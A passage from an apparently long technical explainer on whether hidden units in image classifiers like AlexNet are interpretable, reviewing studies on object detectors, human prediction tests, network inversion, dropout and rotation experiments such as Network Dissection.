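This is because Monarchs are rare among the photographs. If half of the photographs had been Monarchs, with the same recall and specificity, only 5% of the images above the threshold would not have been Monarchs.

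Gale and colleagues use the term "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. They define it as the share of photographs outside the class that exceed the threshold, which would be 5% in this example. The rates they report are instead the share of photographs above the threshold that are outside the class, which would be 97%. Their finding that this rate was at least 0.96 for every hidden unit therefore doesn't mean that the units respond to 96% of photographs outside the class. They also report a rate of more than 99% for the two Monarch units, which is slightly too high given their own counts. An informedness of 0.91 limits the rate to about 98%, and the rate for unit 1199 is just below 99%.

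Someone who guesses "Monarch" whenever the unit fires will usually be wrong, but the unit's output is still useful to later layers. In the example, the unit is about 19 times as likely to fire for a Monarch as for another photograph, so its firing improves the odds of a Monarch from 1 in 580 to about 1 in 30. Several such units together could identify a Monarch fairly reliably, even though none could alone.

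### What deserves to be called an object detector

Six years earlier, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about hidden units. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The second network never received labels for objects, but detecting them was useful for its task because places differ largely in the objects they contain. When the researchers removed as much as they could from photographs of bedrooms without changing the network's classification, the bed remained in 87% of cases.

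For each unit, researchers took the 60 photographs that activated it most and kept only the regions responsible. They found these regions by covering small patches one at a time and recording how much the activation changed. Then they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name a theme the regions shared and mark any that didn't fit. About 60% of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions.

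In the last pooling layer of the places network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling places apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). This is good evidence that training produces such units because they help with the task.

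Zhou and colleagues' figure of 60% of units is much higher than the 4.3% that Gale and colleagues found in conv5, which is essentially the same layer. Much of the difference probably comes from the studies' different criteria and images. Zhou and colleagues accepted any theme, including "blue" and "vertical lines", and used pieces of real photographs, while Gale and colleagues accepted only concrete things and used synthesized images. Zhou and colleagues collected labels only for convolutional and pooling layers, so their result doesn't extend to fc6 or fc7.

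Gale and colleagues object to the name "object detector" because it rests on the top 60 images. By the 75% standard, unit 1199 is a Monarch detector, even though 1,182 Monarchs aren't among its top 60. Gale and colleagues also ran a similar check on units in two later classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Earlier researchers had labelled these units bus detectors by comparing where the units were active with where people had outlined buses. The test set contained 300 buses among 100,000 photographs. Even for the best unit, only 58 of the top 100 photographs showed a bus.

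This evidence against the units is weaker than it may appear. A random sample of 100 photographs would usually contain no bus. One of the VGG-16 units had an average activation of 157.6 for buses and 15.2 for everything else. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one label, so a bus in the background of a photograph with another label would count as an error.

Another problem with the AlexNet measurements is that they compare each unit with one ImageNet class at a time. ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, so if a hidden unit responded to all dogs and nothing else, these measures would count its responses to all but one breed as errors. The bus test avoids this by combining school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. Hidden units need not match the output classes, so a low score for every class doesn't show that a unit detects nothing in particular.

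Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. The strictest standard would reserve the term for localist units. A more moderate standard would require that, at some threshold, a unit responds to more than half of the images in its class and to fewer images outside it. This is still demanding for a rare class. A unit that responded to 621 of the 1,241 Monarchs could respond to at most 620 of the 720,295 other photographs, which is less than 0.1% of them. AlexNet's output units meet this standard on average, since the network's first answer is right 59.3% of the time, but only because the network compares all 1,000 units and takes the highest. A single output unit with a fixed threshold might not do as well.

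Bowers and others found localist units in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, when the networks had to remember several words at once. Networks that learned words one at a time didn't develop them. Gale and colleagues suggest that a network needs dedicated units to keep several items from blending together, and that an image classifier doesn't need them because it handles one photograph at a time. They add that the recurrent networks were far smaller than AlexNet, which could also explain the difference.

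I expect most readers to take "object detector" to mean that you can tell from the unit's activity whether the object is there. In that sense, the evidence favours Gale and colleagues. But the hidden units that Zhou and colleagues described clearly carry information about objects, despite the low scores.

### Predicting which image excites a unit

A person might understand what a unit responds to without being able to name it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested for this kind of understanding by asking people to predict which of two new photographs activates a unit of GoogLeNet more. Participants first saw nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

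Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs. With synthesized images, they were correct 82% of the time, and they were slower and less confident. Without any examples, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Results also differed little between units the researchers picked because they looked easy and units they chose at random.

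Accuracy was fairly high in most layers, which makes hidden units look far easier to read than the 3% or 4% in AlexNet did. But the task is much easier than naming a unit. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, because Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance possible. A participant who noticed only that the strong examples were mostly green would often get the right answer. The researchers write that they were often surprised that participants had identified the correct image, and couldn't say how the participants had done it.

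Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 units in nine models, with about 30 people per unit. Scores with real photographs were around 80% for all nine models. The newer models were more accurate classifiers, but none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Larger training sets didn't help either.

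Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the models. They kept the same example images but took the new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph there still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but accuracy fell sharply, and with synthesized examples it fell almost to chance. The drop has the same cause as the trouble with unit 1199, whose strongest images look like a clean category while the rest don't. They also checked whether the strongest images formed a separate group, which would have made the harder test unfair, and found that activations tapered off smoothly.

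### Differences between layers and models

Testing people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost around $25,000. The following year, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each of the two new photographs, the program calculates

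Δ = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples

and chooses the photograph with the larger Δ. If one photograph has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30, its Δ is 0.30. If the other has 0.40 and 0.45, its Δ is −0.05, so the program chooses the first. The size of the difference determines how much confidence the program assigns to the choice, and the unit's score is the average confidence in the right answer over 20 such tasks.

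The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores across units. The researchers estimate that noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. They also used the program to predict which units in two models would be easiest and hardest, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also checks other automated measures against people's judgements. These include how clear the common theme of a unit's images is and whether the images contain several themes.

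Zimmermann and colleagues used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The average score per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. Most of the variation between models came from their lowest-scoring units. Some models had a distinct group of units with scores only slightly above 0.5, which means the example images were almost no help.

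The differences between layers don't suggest that full connection makes units hard to read. Linear layers, whose units compute the same kind of weighted sum as those in fc6, scored slightly higher than convolutional layers. But this isn't quite a test of layers like fc6, because many linear layers in recent models belong to vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and apply the same linear layer to each patch's list of numbers separately, so a unit in that layer doesn't have its own weight for every part of the image.

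A layer's position in the network mattered more. From the image towards the output, scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers also scored higher. The 2023 study with human participants had found no substantial relationship between position and score in most of its nine models, but it tested only about 84 units per model and could have missed a modest one.

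These two studies don't measure the gap between hidden and output units, because both left out the last layer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a prediction test that used only output units. Its 174 participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and were asked which one activated the unit more. The test was meant to compare ways of synthesizing images, and its task differs too much from the others to compare the results. The naming test on AlexNet is therefore still the most direct measurement of the gap.

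### How much of the score is understanding?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, proposes to score an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions:

gain = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)

The 92% that Borowski and colleagues measured is about 42 percentage points above a baseline close to 50%. But the right baseline may be higher, because participants also see the images that activate the unit least. They can sometimes find the answer by ruling out the photograph that looks like those, without knowing what the unit detects. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' study mentioned how important these least-activating images were.

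In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in two of the models from the 2023 study. They replaced the strong examples with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The original scores were 83% and 80%, so the strong examples added about 23 and 26 points, and ViT-B/32, which had seemed slightly harder to interpret, had the larger gain. A difference of a few points between models or layers in this kind of test is therefore not very informative without the baseline for each.

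Colin and colleagues later designed two tests that participants can't answer by ruling out a wrong option. In one, people see the images that activate a feature most strongly, with the active regions marked, and click where they think it is active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers extracted the features from six vision transformers using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. The features were therefore not single units of the transformers.

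Two of the transformers were trained on named classes, and the other four on images alone or images with captions. The larger class-trained model scored 86 on the clicking test, where 50 is chance, while the other four, which are about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of the larger class-trained model's features also agreed more often. Besides naming the output units, class labels may therefore make hidden features easier to read. But these models differ in other ways too, and captions are also a form of labelling.

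People's confidence poorly predicted how well they had understood a feature. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained only on images, even though DINOv2 came last in the clicking test and people's descriptions of its features agreed least.

The best predictor of the clicking score was how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six models. People have something definite to look at when a feature is active in one small region, but they have to guess what the regions share when it is active over most of the picture. But six models is a small sample, and the 2023 study found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units.

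## Why can a unit connected to everything respond to something diffuse?

When people had to click where a feature was active, they did worst with features that were active over most of the picture. A unit in fc6 is an extreme case, because it produces one number for the whole photograph from evidence that may be anywhere in it. The unit detects a diffuse feature if that evidence is spread over the whole image and many inputs rather than coming from a single object or region. Full connection makes such features possible, but whether a unit detects one depends on the weights it learns.

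### Counting the connections

A conv5 filter covers 3 by 3 positions of conv4's output grid. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided AlexNet between two graphics processors, so each conv5 filter receives input from only half of conv4's 384 filters. It therefore has 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights, and the network reuses all of them at each of 169 positions. A unit in fc6 has 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 weights and uses each one once per photograph.

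The patch that a conv5 unit sees is larger than one might expect. Its width in pixels, called the receptive field, grows from layer to layer:

r_new = r_old + (k − 1) × s

Each layer widens a unit's receptive field by (k − 1) × s pixels, where k is the width of the filter in grid cells and s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. A conv4 unit's field is 131 pixels wide, and neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart, so a conv5 unit's field is 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 pixels wide. Pooling raises this to 195. The cells are then 32 pixels apart, and an fc6 unit covers six of them in each direction, which gives 195 + 5 × 32 = 355. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) lists the same widths. The input is only 227 pixels wide, so the rest of the fc6 unit's field falls on the blank padding around the image.

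A square 163 pixels wide covers about half of the input, and after pooling, the field of a unit near the centre covers almost all of it. In theory, then, the step from conv5 to fc6 doesn't widen the field very much. It may widen it more in practice, because a unit doesn't always use its whole field. Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier paper, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), reconstructed an image from a central block of 5 by 5 positions in each layer. In some layers, the reconstructed part was clearly smaller than the theoretical field.

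According to the same paper, a fully connected layer is equivalent to a convolutional layer whose filters are as large as the image. An fc6 unit is a 6-by-6 filter on a 6-by-6 grid, so it fits in only one position. A fully connected layer therefore does the same kind of computation as other convolutional layers, but with the largest possible filters.

The number of inputs also can't explain why output units are easier to interpret than units in fc7. Both kinds of unit have 4,096 inputs and can combine evidence from the whole photograph, but only output units have a labelled target.

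### What a researcher loses

For a conv5 filter, a researcher can crop each photograph to the 163-pixel square around the position with the highest activation. Nine such squares are easier to compare than nine whole photographs. The equivalent crop for an fc6 unit is the entire image.

A conv5 filter also produces a 13-by-13 map of activations, which a researcher can lay over the picture. When someone moves in front of the webcam, the bright spot on filter 151's map moves with their face. An fc6 unit has no such map, and arranging all 4,096 activations in a grid doesn't help. Yosinski and colleagues note that the order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so a unit's position in the grid has no meaning.

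Methods that trace an activation back to the pixels can partly replace the activation map that a fully connected unit lacks, but they work badly for a diffuse feature. Suppose a conv5 filter detects water and outputs 1 at all 36 positions of the pooled grid. An fc6 unit gives each of these outputs a weight of 0.5 and has a bias of −10, so its activation is 18 − 10 = 8. Setting any one position to zero lowers the activation only to 7.5, so a heatmap of these effects would be evenly grey.

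Another fc6 unit could have a weight of 18 on the water filter at a single position and zero at the other 35. Its activation for the same photograph would also be 8, but setting that one position to zero would reduce the activation to zero. Both units have 9,216 connections, but only the first responds to something diffuse, a generally watery scene. The second responds to water in a particular place.

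Cropping the image before it enters the network partly avoids the problem. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe a system that proposes about 2,000 regions in a photograph, stretches each to 227 by 227 pixels and runs it through AlexNet separately. To see what a unit detects, they ranked about 10 million regions by its activation and displayed the highest. They did this for the pooled conv5 units, one of which responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. The method would also work for fc6, since each region becomes a complete input.

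### Does training favour one place?

Training for classification may do little to make fc6 units depend on a particular location. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik tested how much classification depends on location by destroying the spatial information in conv5's output. They trained linear classifiers on the activations for photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 classes such as "bicycle" and "sheep". They scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which is higher when photographs that contain a class rank above those that don't.

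With the full 6-by-6 grids, the score was 65.6%. Keeping only the largest value in each filter's grid lowered it to 62.5%, and shuffling the positions lowered it to 59.5%. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, keeping only the largest value reduced accuracy from 43.2% to 41.5%. But when the task was to find objects and draw boxes around them, the same change cut the score from 47.6% to 25.4%.

Knowing that a photograph contains fur and whiskers somewhere is nearly enough to classify it. A classifier can therefore collect evidence from all over the image and lose little accuracy by ignoring where it came from, and full connection lets a single unit do this. A network trained to locate objects might have less diffuse units in the same layers, though these results don't show whether it would.

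### Reconstructing photographs from the fully connected layers

Another possible explanation is that fc6 no longer contains information about where things were in the photograph. If so, it should be impossible to reconstruct the photograph's layout from fc6's activations. Researchers have tested this by trying to reverse the network, a procedure called inversion.

The 2014 inversion paper records a layer's activations for a photograph and then searches for an image that produces nearly the same ones:

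x* = argmin_x [‖Φ(x) − Φ_0‖² / ‖Φ_0‖² + R(x)]

Φ_0 is the photograph's list of activations, Φ(x) is the list for the candidate image, and R(x) penalizes unnatural images, as in activation maximization. "Argmin" picks the image with the lowest value instead of the highest. The search starts from noise, so everything it recovers must come from the activations or the penalty.

The images recovered from the convolutional layers were faithful to the original, though fuzzier in later layers. Those recovered from fc6 and fc7 contained parts similar to the original's, but arranged differently. Inverting the fc7 activations for a photograph of a flamingo produced several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. AlexNet barely distinguishes these images from the original, so fc7's activations apparently contain little information about how many flamingos there are or where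 they stand.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, reached a different conclusion by training a decoder network for each layer to reconstruct photographs from that layer's activations. Each decoder was trained to minimize the squared difference from the original pixels. The reconstruction that minimizes this error is the average of all natural images that could have produced the activations. If a bird could equally well be on the left or on the right, the decoder should draw a faint bird on both sides, so blur shows which details the activations don't determine.

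The reconstruction error was about twice as large for fc6 as for conv5, so the step to full connection loses detail. Even so, the images from fc6, fc7 and fc8 had the right colours, and the large objects were in roughly the right places. The decoder recovered positions that the search had lost. No unit in these layers has a map, so that information must be in the pattern across units.

Some of this detail may come from the decoder, which learns what photographs usually look like. A similar decoder often coloured grass and sky correctly from only the edge information in a greyscale image. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green or blue. The decoder for fc8 reproduced the altered colours, which it could hardly have inferred from the shape of an apple.

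They also tested which fc8 activations held this information. Setting the five highest to zero made little difference to the reconstruction, while keeping only those five made it much worse. Most of the information about the picture was in the low scores of classes that the network had not predicted. The output layer therefore also carries a distributed code for things like colour, even though each of its units stands for a named class.

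In fc6 and fc7, the researchers replaced every non-zero activation with the same constant, which keeps only the information about which units are active. The reconstructions hardly changed, especially for fc6. Agrawal and colleagues found that this change lowered the classification score for fc6 only from 71.7% to 71.5%. About 16% of fc6 units, roughly 660, are active for a typical image, and most of the layer's information about the image is in which units are active.

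Dosovitskiy and Brox also set half of the activations to zero. Removing the weakest half did little harm, but removing a random half did much more. The stronger activations evidently matter more, although their exact values don't matter.

All of this is compatible with diffuse units but doesn't require them, because a layer of 4,096 perfectly readable detectors could also support a good reconstruction. When Dosovitskiy and Brox activated one unit at a time and left the others at zero, the decoder's images were easiest to interpret for fc8. The image for "apple" looked like an average of many apple photographs, though the fc8 images for some classes were still hard to recognize.

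### Flickering under camera noise

In webcam tests by Yosinski and colleagues, camera noise disturbed fc6 and fc7 but not the face and text detectors in conv5. This might seem to show that being fully connected makes a unit unstable.

However, adding up many inputs doesn't generally make a unit less stable, and it should make the unit steadier when the inputs agree. If n inputs all have weight w and each varies independently by σ, their weighted sum varies by wσ√n. Evidence of size e in every input adds up to nwe. With 9,216 inputs, the noise is 96 times as large as with one input, and the evidence is 9,216 times as large.

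This argument is rough because real activations aren't independent, but it suggests that the flicker depends on the scene. The webcam showed none of the 1,000 classes, so the evidence for and against many of them may have nearly cancelled out, and a small change could then push a unit above or below zero. The output probabilities flickered too, so the flicker doesn't distinguish hidden units from output units. The observation was also informal, made by watching the activations on a screen.

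### How many units does a class need?

If full connection spreads information thinly, a classifier should need many fully connected units to recognize a class. To test this, Agrawal and colleagues cropped the objects from the PASCAL photographs and trained a linear classifier for each class on the activations of a layer. They ranked the units by the size of their weights, then trained new classifiers on only the top unit, the top two, the top three and so on.

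The table shows how many units each class needed to reach 50% and 90% of the whole layer's performance. Each entry gives the median over the 20 classes, followed by the range. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers continued training the network on PASCAL after ImageNet.

| Layer | Units available | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 10 (1–25) | 40 (15–100) |
| conv5, fine-tuned | 256 | 5 (1–20) | 35 (10–80) |
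| fc7 | 4,096 | 2 (1–11) | 36 (8–40) |
| fc7, fine-tuned | 4,096 | 1 (1–3) | 7.5 (2–40) |

A typical class needed about 36 of the 4,096 units in fc7 (less than 1%), so no single unit was enough. But it needed slightly more units in conv5, and a much larger share of the layer (40 of 256, or 16%), even though conv5 isn't fully connected.

This comparison favours fc7, because the best of 4,096 units is likely to be better than the best of 256 by chance alone. Agrawal and colleagues also measured selectivity by entropy, which is low when the images that activate a unit belong to few classes. By this measure, selectivity increased steadily from conv1 to fc7. If units became diffuse only because they receive more inputs, we would expect selectivity to fall at fc6.

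The effect of fine-tuning is stronger evidence. Before fine-tuning, a single fc7 unit was enough to reach 50% of full performance for seven of the 20 classes. Afterwards, a single unit was enough for 18. Fine-tuning changed the connections' weights but not their number, so a fully connected hidden unit can evidently become quite selective when the task has few, broad classes.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the code is mostly distributed, with a few conv5 filters that act almost as detectors for a single class, such as "bicycle" or "cat". They add that different classes mostly rely on different conv5 filters, and take this as further evidence of a distributed code. That inference is doubtful, because classes would also rely on different filters if each had its own small, dedicated group.

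### What the fully connected layers contribute

Girshick and colleagues tested the same three layers in their object detection system. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's output and scored it on PASCAL VOC 2007, with and without fine-tuning.

| Layer used | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 after pooling | 44.2% | 47.3% | 3.1 |
| fc6 | 46.2% | 53.1% | 6.9 |
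| fc7 | 44.7% | 54.2% | 9.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the fully connected layers added almost nothing to the score. Removing fc7 slightly raised it, although the layer holds 16.8 million weights, about 29% of the network's total. Removing fc6 as well lowered the score by only two points and left just 6% of the network's parameters.

Fine-tuning improved fc6 and fc7 much more than conv5. Girshick and colleagues infer that conv5's features are general and that the fully connected layers learn how to combine them for a given task. This would help explain why fc6 and fc7 units are hard to name. Features that are useful for many tasks, such as fur, wheels and text, often have everyday names. A combination that helps separate the 1,000 ImageNet classes may have no other use, in which case nobody would have needed a word for it.

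Researchers can prune, or delete, most of the weights in trained fully connected layers with little loss of accuracy, so a unit doesn't need all of its connections. If pruning removed nine tenths of an fc6 unit's weights, the unit would keep about 920 inputs, fewer than a conv5 filter has. But those inputs could still come from all 36 positions, and from filters that detect quite different things. The unit's weights would be easier to inspect, but its feature would not necessarily be less diffuse.

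Yosinski and colleagues suggest a related change for networks that people build on top of conv4 or conv5. Because some filters in these layers already detect natural parts such as faces and wheels, a later unit may need to combine only a few of them. They propose to favour sparse connections, so that most of the weights are zero from the start. (Training networks to be sparse so that people can read them is a separate subject, covered under "Can hidden layers be made easier to read?")

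### Does dropout spread information across units?

Krizhevsky and colleagues used dropout in fc6 and fc7 but not in conv5, so dropout is another possible reason the fully connected layers might be harder to interpret.

If only one unit detects whiskers, dropout removes that information for about half of the training photographs. If five units detect whiskers, the chance of losing all five at once is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. By this argument, training should favour codes that repeat important information across several units.

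Redundancy can protect information without making units hard to read. For example, the network could have five identical whisker detectors, each easy to name. It could also protect the information by spreading whiskers, wheels and water over the same 15 units in different combinations, but then no unit would have a simple description.

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), the paper that introduced dropout, suggests that dropout could make hidden units easier to interpret, because a unit that can't rely on particular other units seems more likely to detect something describable. However, the paper is about accuracy on new images, not interpretability.

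The case for mixed units comes from *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024), which treats a layer as a channel that loses some of its signals. If C is the amount of information that the layers can carry without dropout and D is the share of units silenced, a code without redundancy retains

C(1 − D)^N

after N layers with dropout. For AlexNet's two layers and D = 1/2, that is a quarter of C. A code that spreads each feature redundantly over several units can be repaired after each layer, and would keep up to C(1 − D), or half. This describes what an efficient code would look like, not what training actually finds.

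However, *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) reports that stronger dropout increased the number of localist units in an experiment with small networks. It explains this by comparing two codes under 20% dropout. A fully distributed code loses about 20% of its information every time, whereas a single dedicated unit keeps everything 80% of the time and loses everything the other 20%.

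The average loss is the same for both, so it doesn't favour dedicated units. Their advantage comes from duplicates, because several units for the same class are unlikely to disappear together. The networks had only ten classes and enough hidden units for many duplicates per class. AlexNet has about four fc7 units for each of its 1,000 classes, and Gale and colleagues found no localist units there.

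*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a drawback of redundancy. Its experiment used networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, trained on three small logic tasks with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. Dropout reduced the effective number of features by as much as half, with the largest reductions in the narrowest networks. The paper suggests that copies of important features crowd out less important ones. Units could then respond to several features even though the layer as a whole represents fewer.

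Dosovitskiy and Brox provide the most direct evidence from AlexNet, but it is mixed. In the network trained for classification with dropout, the pattern of active units mattered but their exact values did not, a result that did not hold in the versions they trained to reconstruct images. Those versions differed in both task and use of dropout, so dropout may not be the cause. Removing a random half of the units in fc6 or fc7 also substantially damaged the reconstructions, even though dropout had removed a random half at every training step. Dropout might protect information about the class without protecting colour and position, which the classifier needs less.

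A better test would be to train two copies of AlexNet, one with dropout and one without, and show people images for random fc6 units from both. Dropout could plausibly affect these units, but without this comparison even the direction of its effect is uncertain.

### Later designs

Many later image classifiers have no hidden fully connected layers like fc6 and fc7. A residual network such as ResNet-50 averages the activations of each of its last convolutional filters over all positions and passes the averages directly to the output layer. Its only fully connected units are therefore the output units, which correspond to named classes, and every filter before them has an activation map.

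This didn't make the hidden units easy to interpret. In the prediction tests, strong example images helped people only moderately with ResNet-50. GoogLeNet's filters also have maps, yet one filter responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that such mixed units become more common in GoogLeNet's later layers. It suggests that this is because the features there are rarer, which makes it easier for a layer to store more features than it has units.

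An fc6 unit receives every channel (every number that describes a position) from all positions at once. A unit in a vision transformer's linear layer also receives every channel, but from one patch at a time, so it still has a map of its responses across the image. The linear layers that Zimmermann and colleagues scored, many of them from transformers, were slightly easier to interpret than convolutional layers, so receiving every channel doesn't in itself seem to make a unit harder to interpret.

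However, the transformer's map is harder to interpret than a convolutional one, because attention layers between the linear layers copy information from one patch to another. A unit may be active at a patch of sky because of a bird elsewhere in the photograph, and cropping the photograph to that patch would then remove the bird.

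## Is a feature held by one unit or by a combination of units?

Unit 22 of fc6 looks like a mixture when researchers study it alone, but each unit in the next layer, fc7, combines all 4,096 activations from fc6, each with its own weight. The network could therefore distinguish turtles, divers and trucks even if no single unit does.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, and the photographs contain three features. Feature A produces the activations (1, 0), feature B produces (0, 1), and feature C produces (0.7, 0.7). Someone who studied only unit 1 would find that it responds to both A and C, and might call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. But the next layer can separate all three features with ordinary units. If h_1 and h_2 are the two activations, it can calculate

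a = max(0, h_1 − h_2)

b = max(0, h_2 − h_1)

c = max(0, h_1 + h_2 − 1)

| Photograph contains | h_1 | h_2 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As long as each photograph contains only one of the features, each new unit responds only to its own feature. The first layer had no unit for C. It represented C as a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, in this case equal amounts of both. Because of this, when A and B occur together, the next layer detects a strong C and misses both A and B, as the last row shows.

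If most features in fc6 resemble C, describing the layer one unit at a time is the wrong approach. To test whether they do, researchers have compared single units with arbitrary directions.

### Random directions

The images that most excite unit i are the images x with the highest ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, where φ(x) is the layer's list of activations for x, and e_i is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) replaces e_i with a list of random numbers, v, to find the images with the highest randomly weighted sum of all the units' activations.

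"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compares the images that most activate single hidden units with those that most activate random directions, which are random combinations of units. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s with a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, tested with validation photographs, the images for random directions again seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. The paper concludes that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, not in the individual units.

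The researchers judged this by looking at the rows of images, and didn't count how many units or directions had a recognizable theme.

We can also expect top images to look alike for almost any direction in a late layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that photographs of the same kind of animal have similar activations in fc7, so the photographs with the highest activations along a random direction will often be similar to one another. Their shared theme then shows that the layer groups similar photographs together, but not that later layers use that direction. Szegedy and colleagues also acknowledge that the top images don't show how the layer behaves on the rest of its inputs.

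### Rotating a layer

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and scenes and textures for whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. For each convolutional unit, they enlarged its activation map to the size of the image and marked the positions where the unit was most active, choosing the threshold so that only 0.5% of all positions in the collection exceeded it. They then compared the marked area M with the area L that carries a concept's label:

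IoU = area in both M and L / area in either M or L

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If a unit's marked area and the dogs each cover 100 pixels but share only 10, the score is 10/190, or 0.053, and the unit counts as a dog detector. The researchers report that raising or lowering the threshold changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

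To compare units with directions, they rotated the layer. Rotating the two-unit example by 45 degrees replaces its activations with

h_1′ = (h_1 + h_2) / √2

h_2′ = (h_2 − h_1) / √2

Feature A becomes (0.71, −0.71), B becomes (0.71, 0.71) and C becomes (0.99, 0). The first new unit responds to all three features. No information is lost, because the next layer can undo the rotation.

Bau and colleagues did the same to the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on places, using a random rotation Q. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated network computes g(QᵀQf(x)), which equals g(f(x)), so its accuracy can't change. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew steadily with the angle. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant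 drop in both networks it tested. For most concepts, the best original unit also matched the labelled areas better than the best unit of the rotated layer.

The units of conv5 are therefore better places to look for concepts than random directions. They may not be the best places, because the random rotation test compared them only with random alternatives. Bau and colleagues say that a concept will often align with a combination of several units, and their test wasn't designed to find such combinations.

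### Can both results be right?

Bau and colleagues quote Szegedy and colleagues' claim and present their own result as evidence against it. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that both the claim and the result could be correct.

The two results probably concern different layers. Szegedy and colleagues don't say which layer of AlexNet they used, but they write about "the last feature layer", which would be fc7. They looked for any resemblance between whole photographs, whereas Bau and colleagues required a unit to be active in the right part of the image. A direction whose top photographs all show dogs would pass Szegedy and colleagues' test even if its activity had nothing to do with where the dogs are. Szegedy and colleagues also judged the photographs themselves, while Bau and colleagues scored units against a fixed list of labels. A unit that detects something missing from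 that list scores badly, however clear its theme.

Network Dissection can't settle the matter by scoring rotated versions of fc6 and fc7, because it needs an activation map and a fully connected unit doesn't have one. The original paper scores only convolutional units, and *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, scores only each network's last convolutional layer, where it counts 49 object detectors for 21 different objects in the ImageNet version of AlexNet.

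Two workarounds seem possible. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so one could compare them with a single activation per image, though this would leave out objects and parts. Alternatively, an fc6 unit is equivalent to a 6-by-6 filter on a 6-by-6 grid, so a larger input image would give the filter more positions and produce a coarse map. Until someone tries something like this, the rotation result covers only conv5, and it is unknown whether fc6 units are any easier to interpret than random directions.

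### Why single units are somewhat special

There is a theoretical reason to expect individual units to matter in any layer with a rectifier, which turns negative values into zero. The rectifier acts on each unit separately, so it treats the units' axes differently from all other directions.

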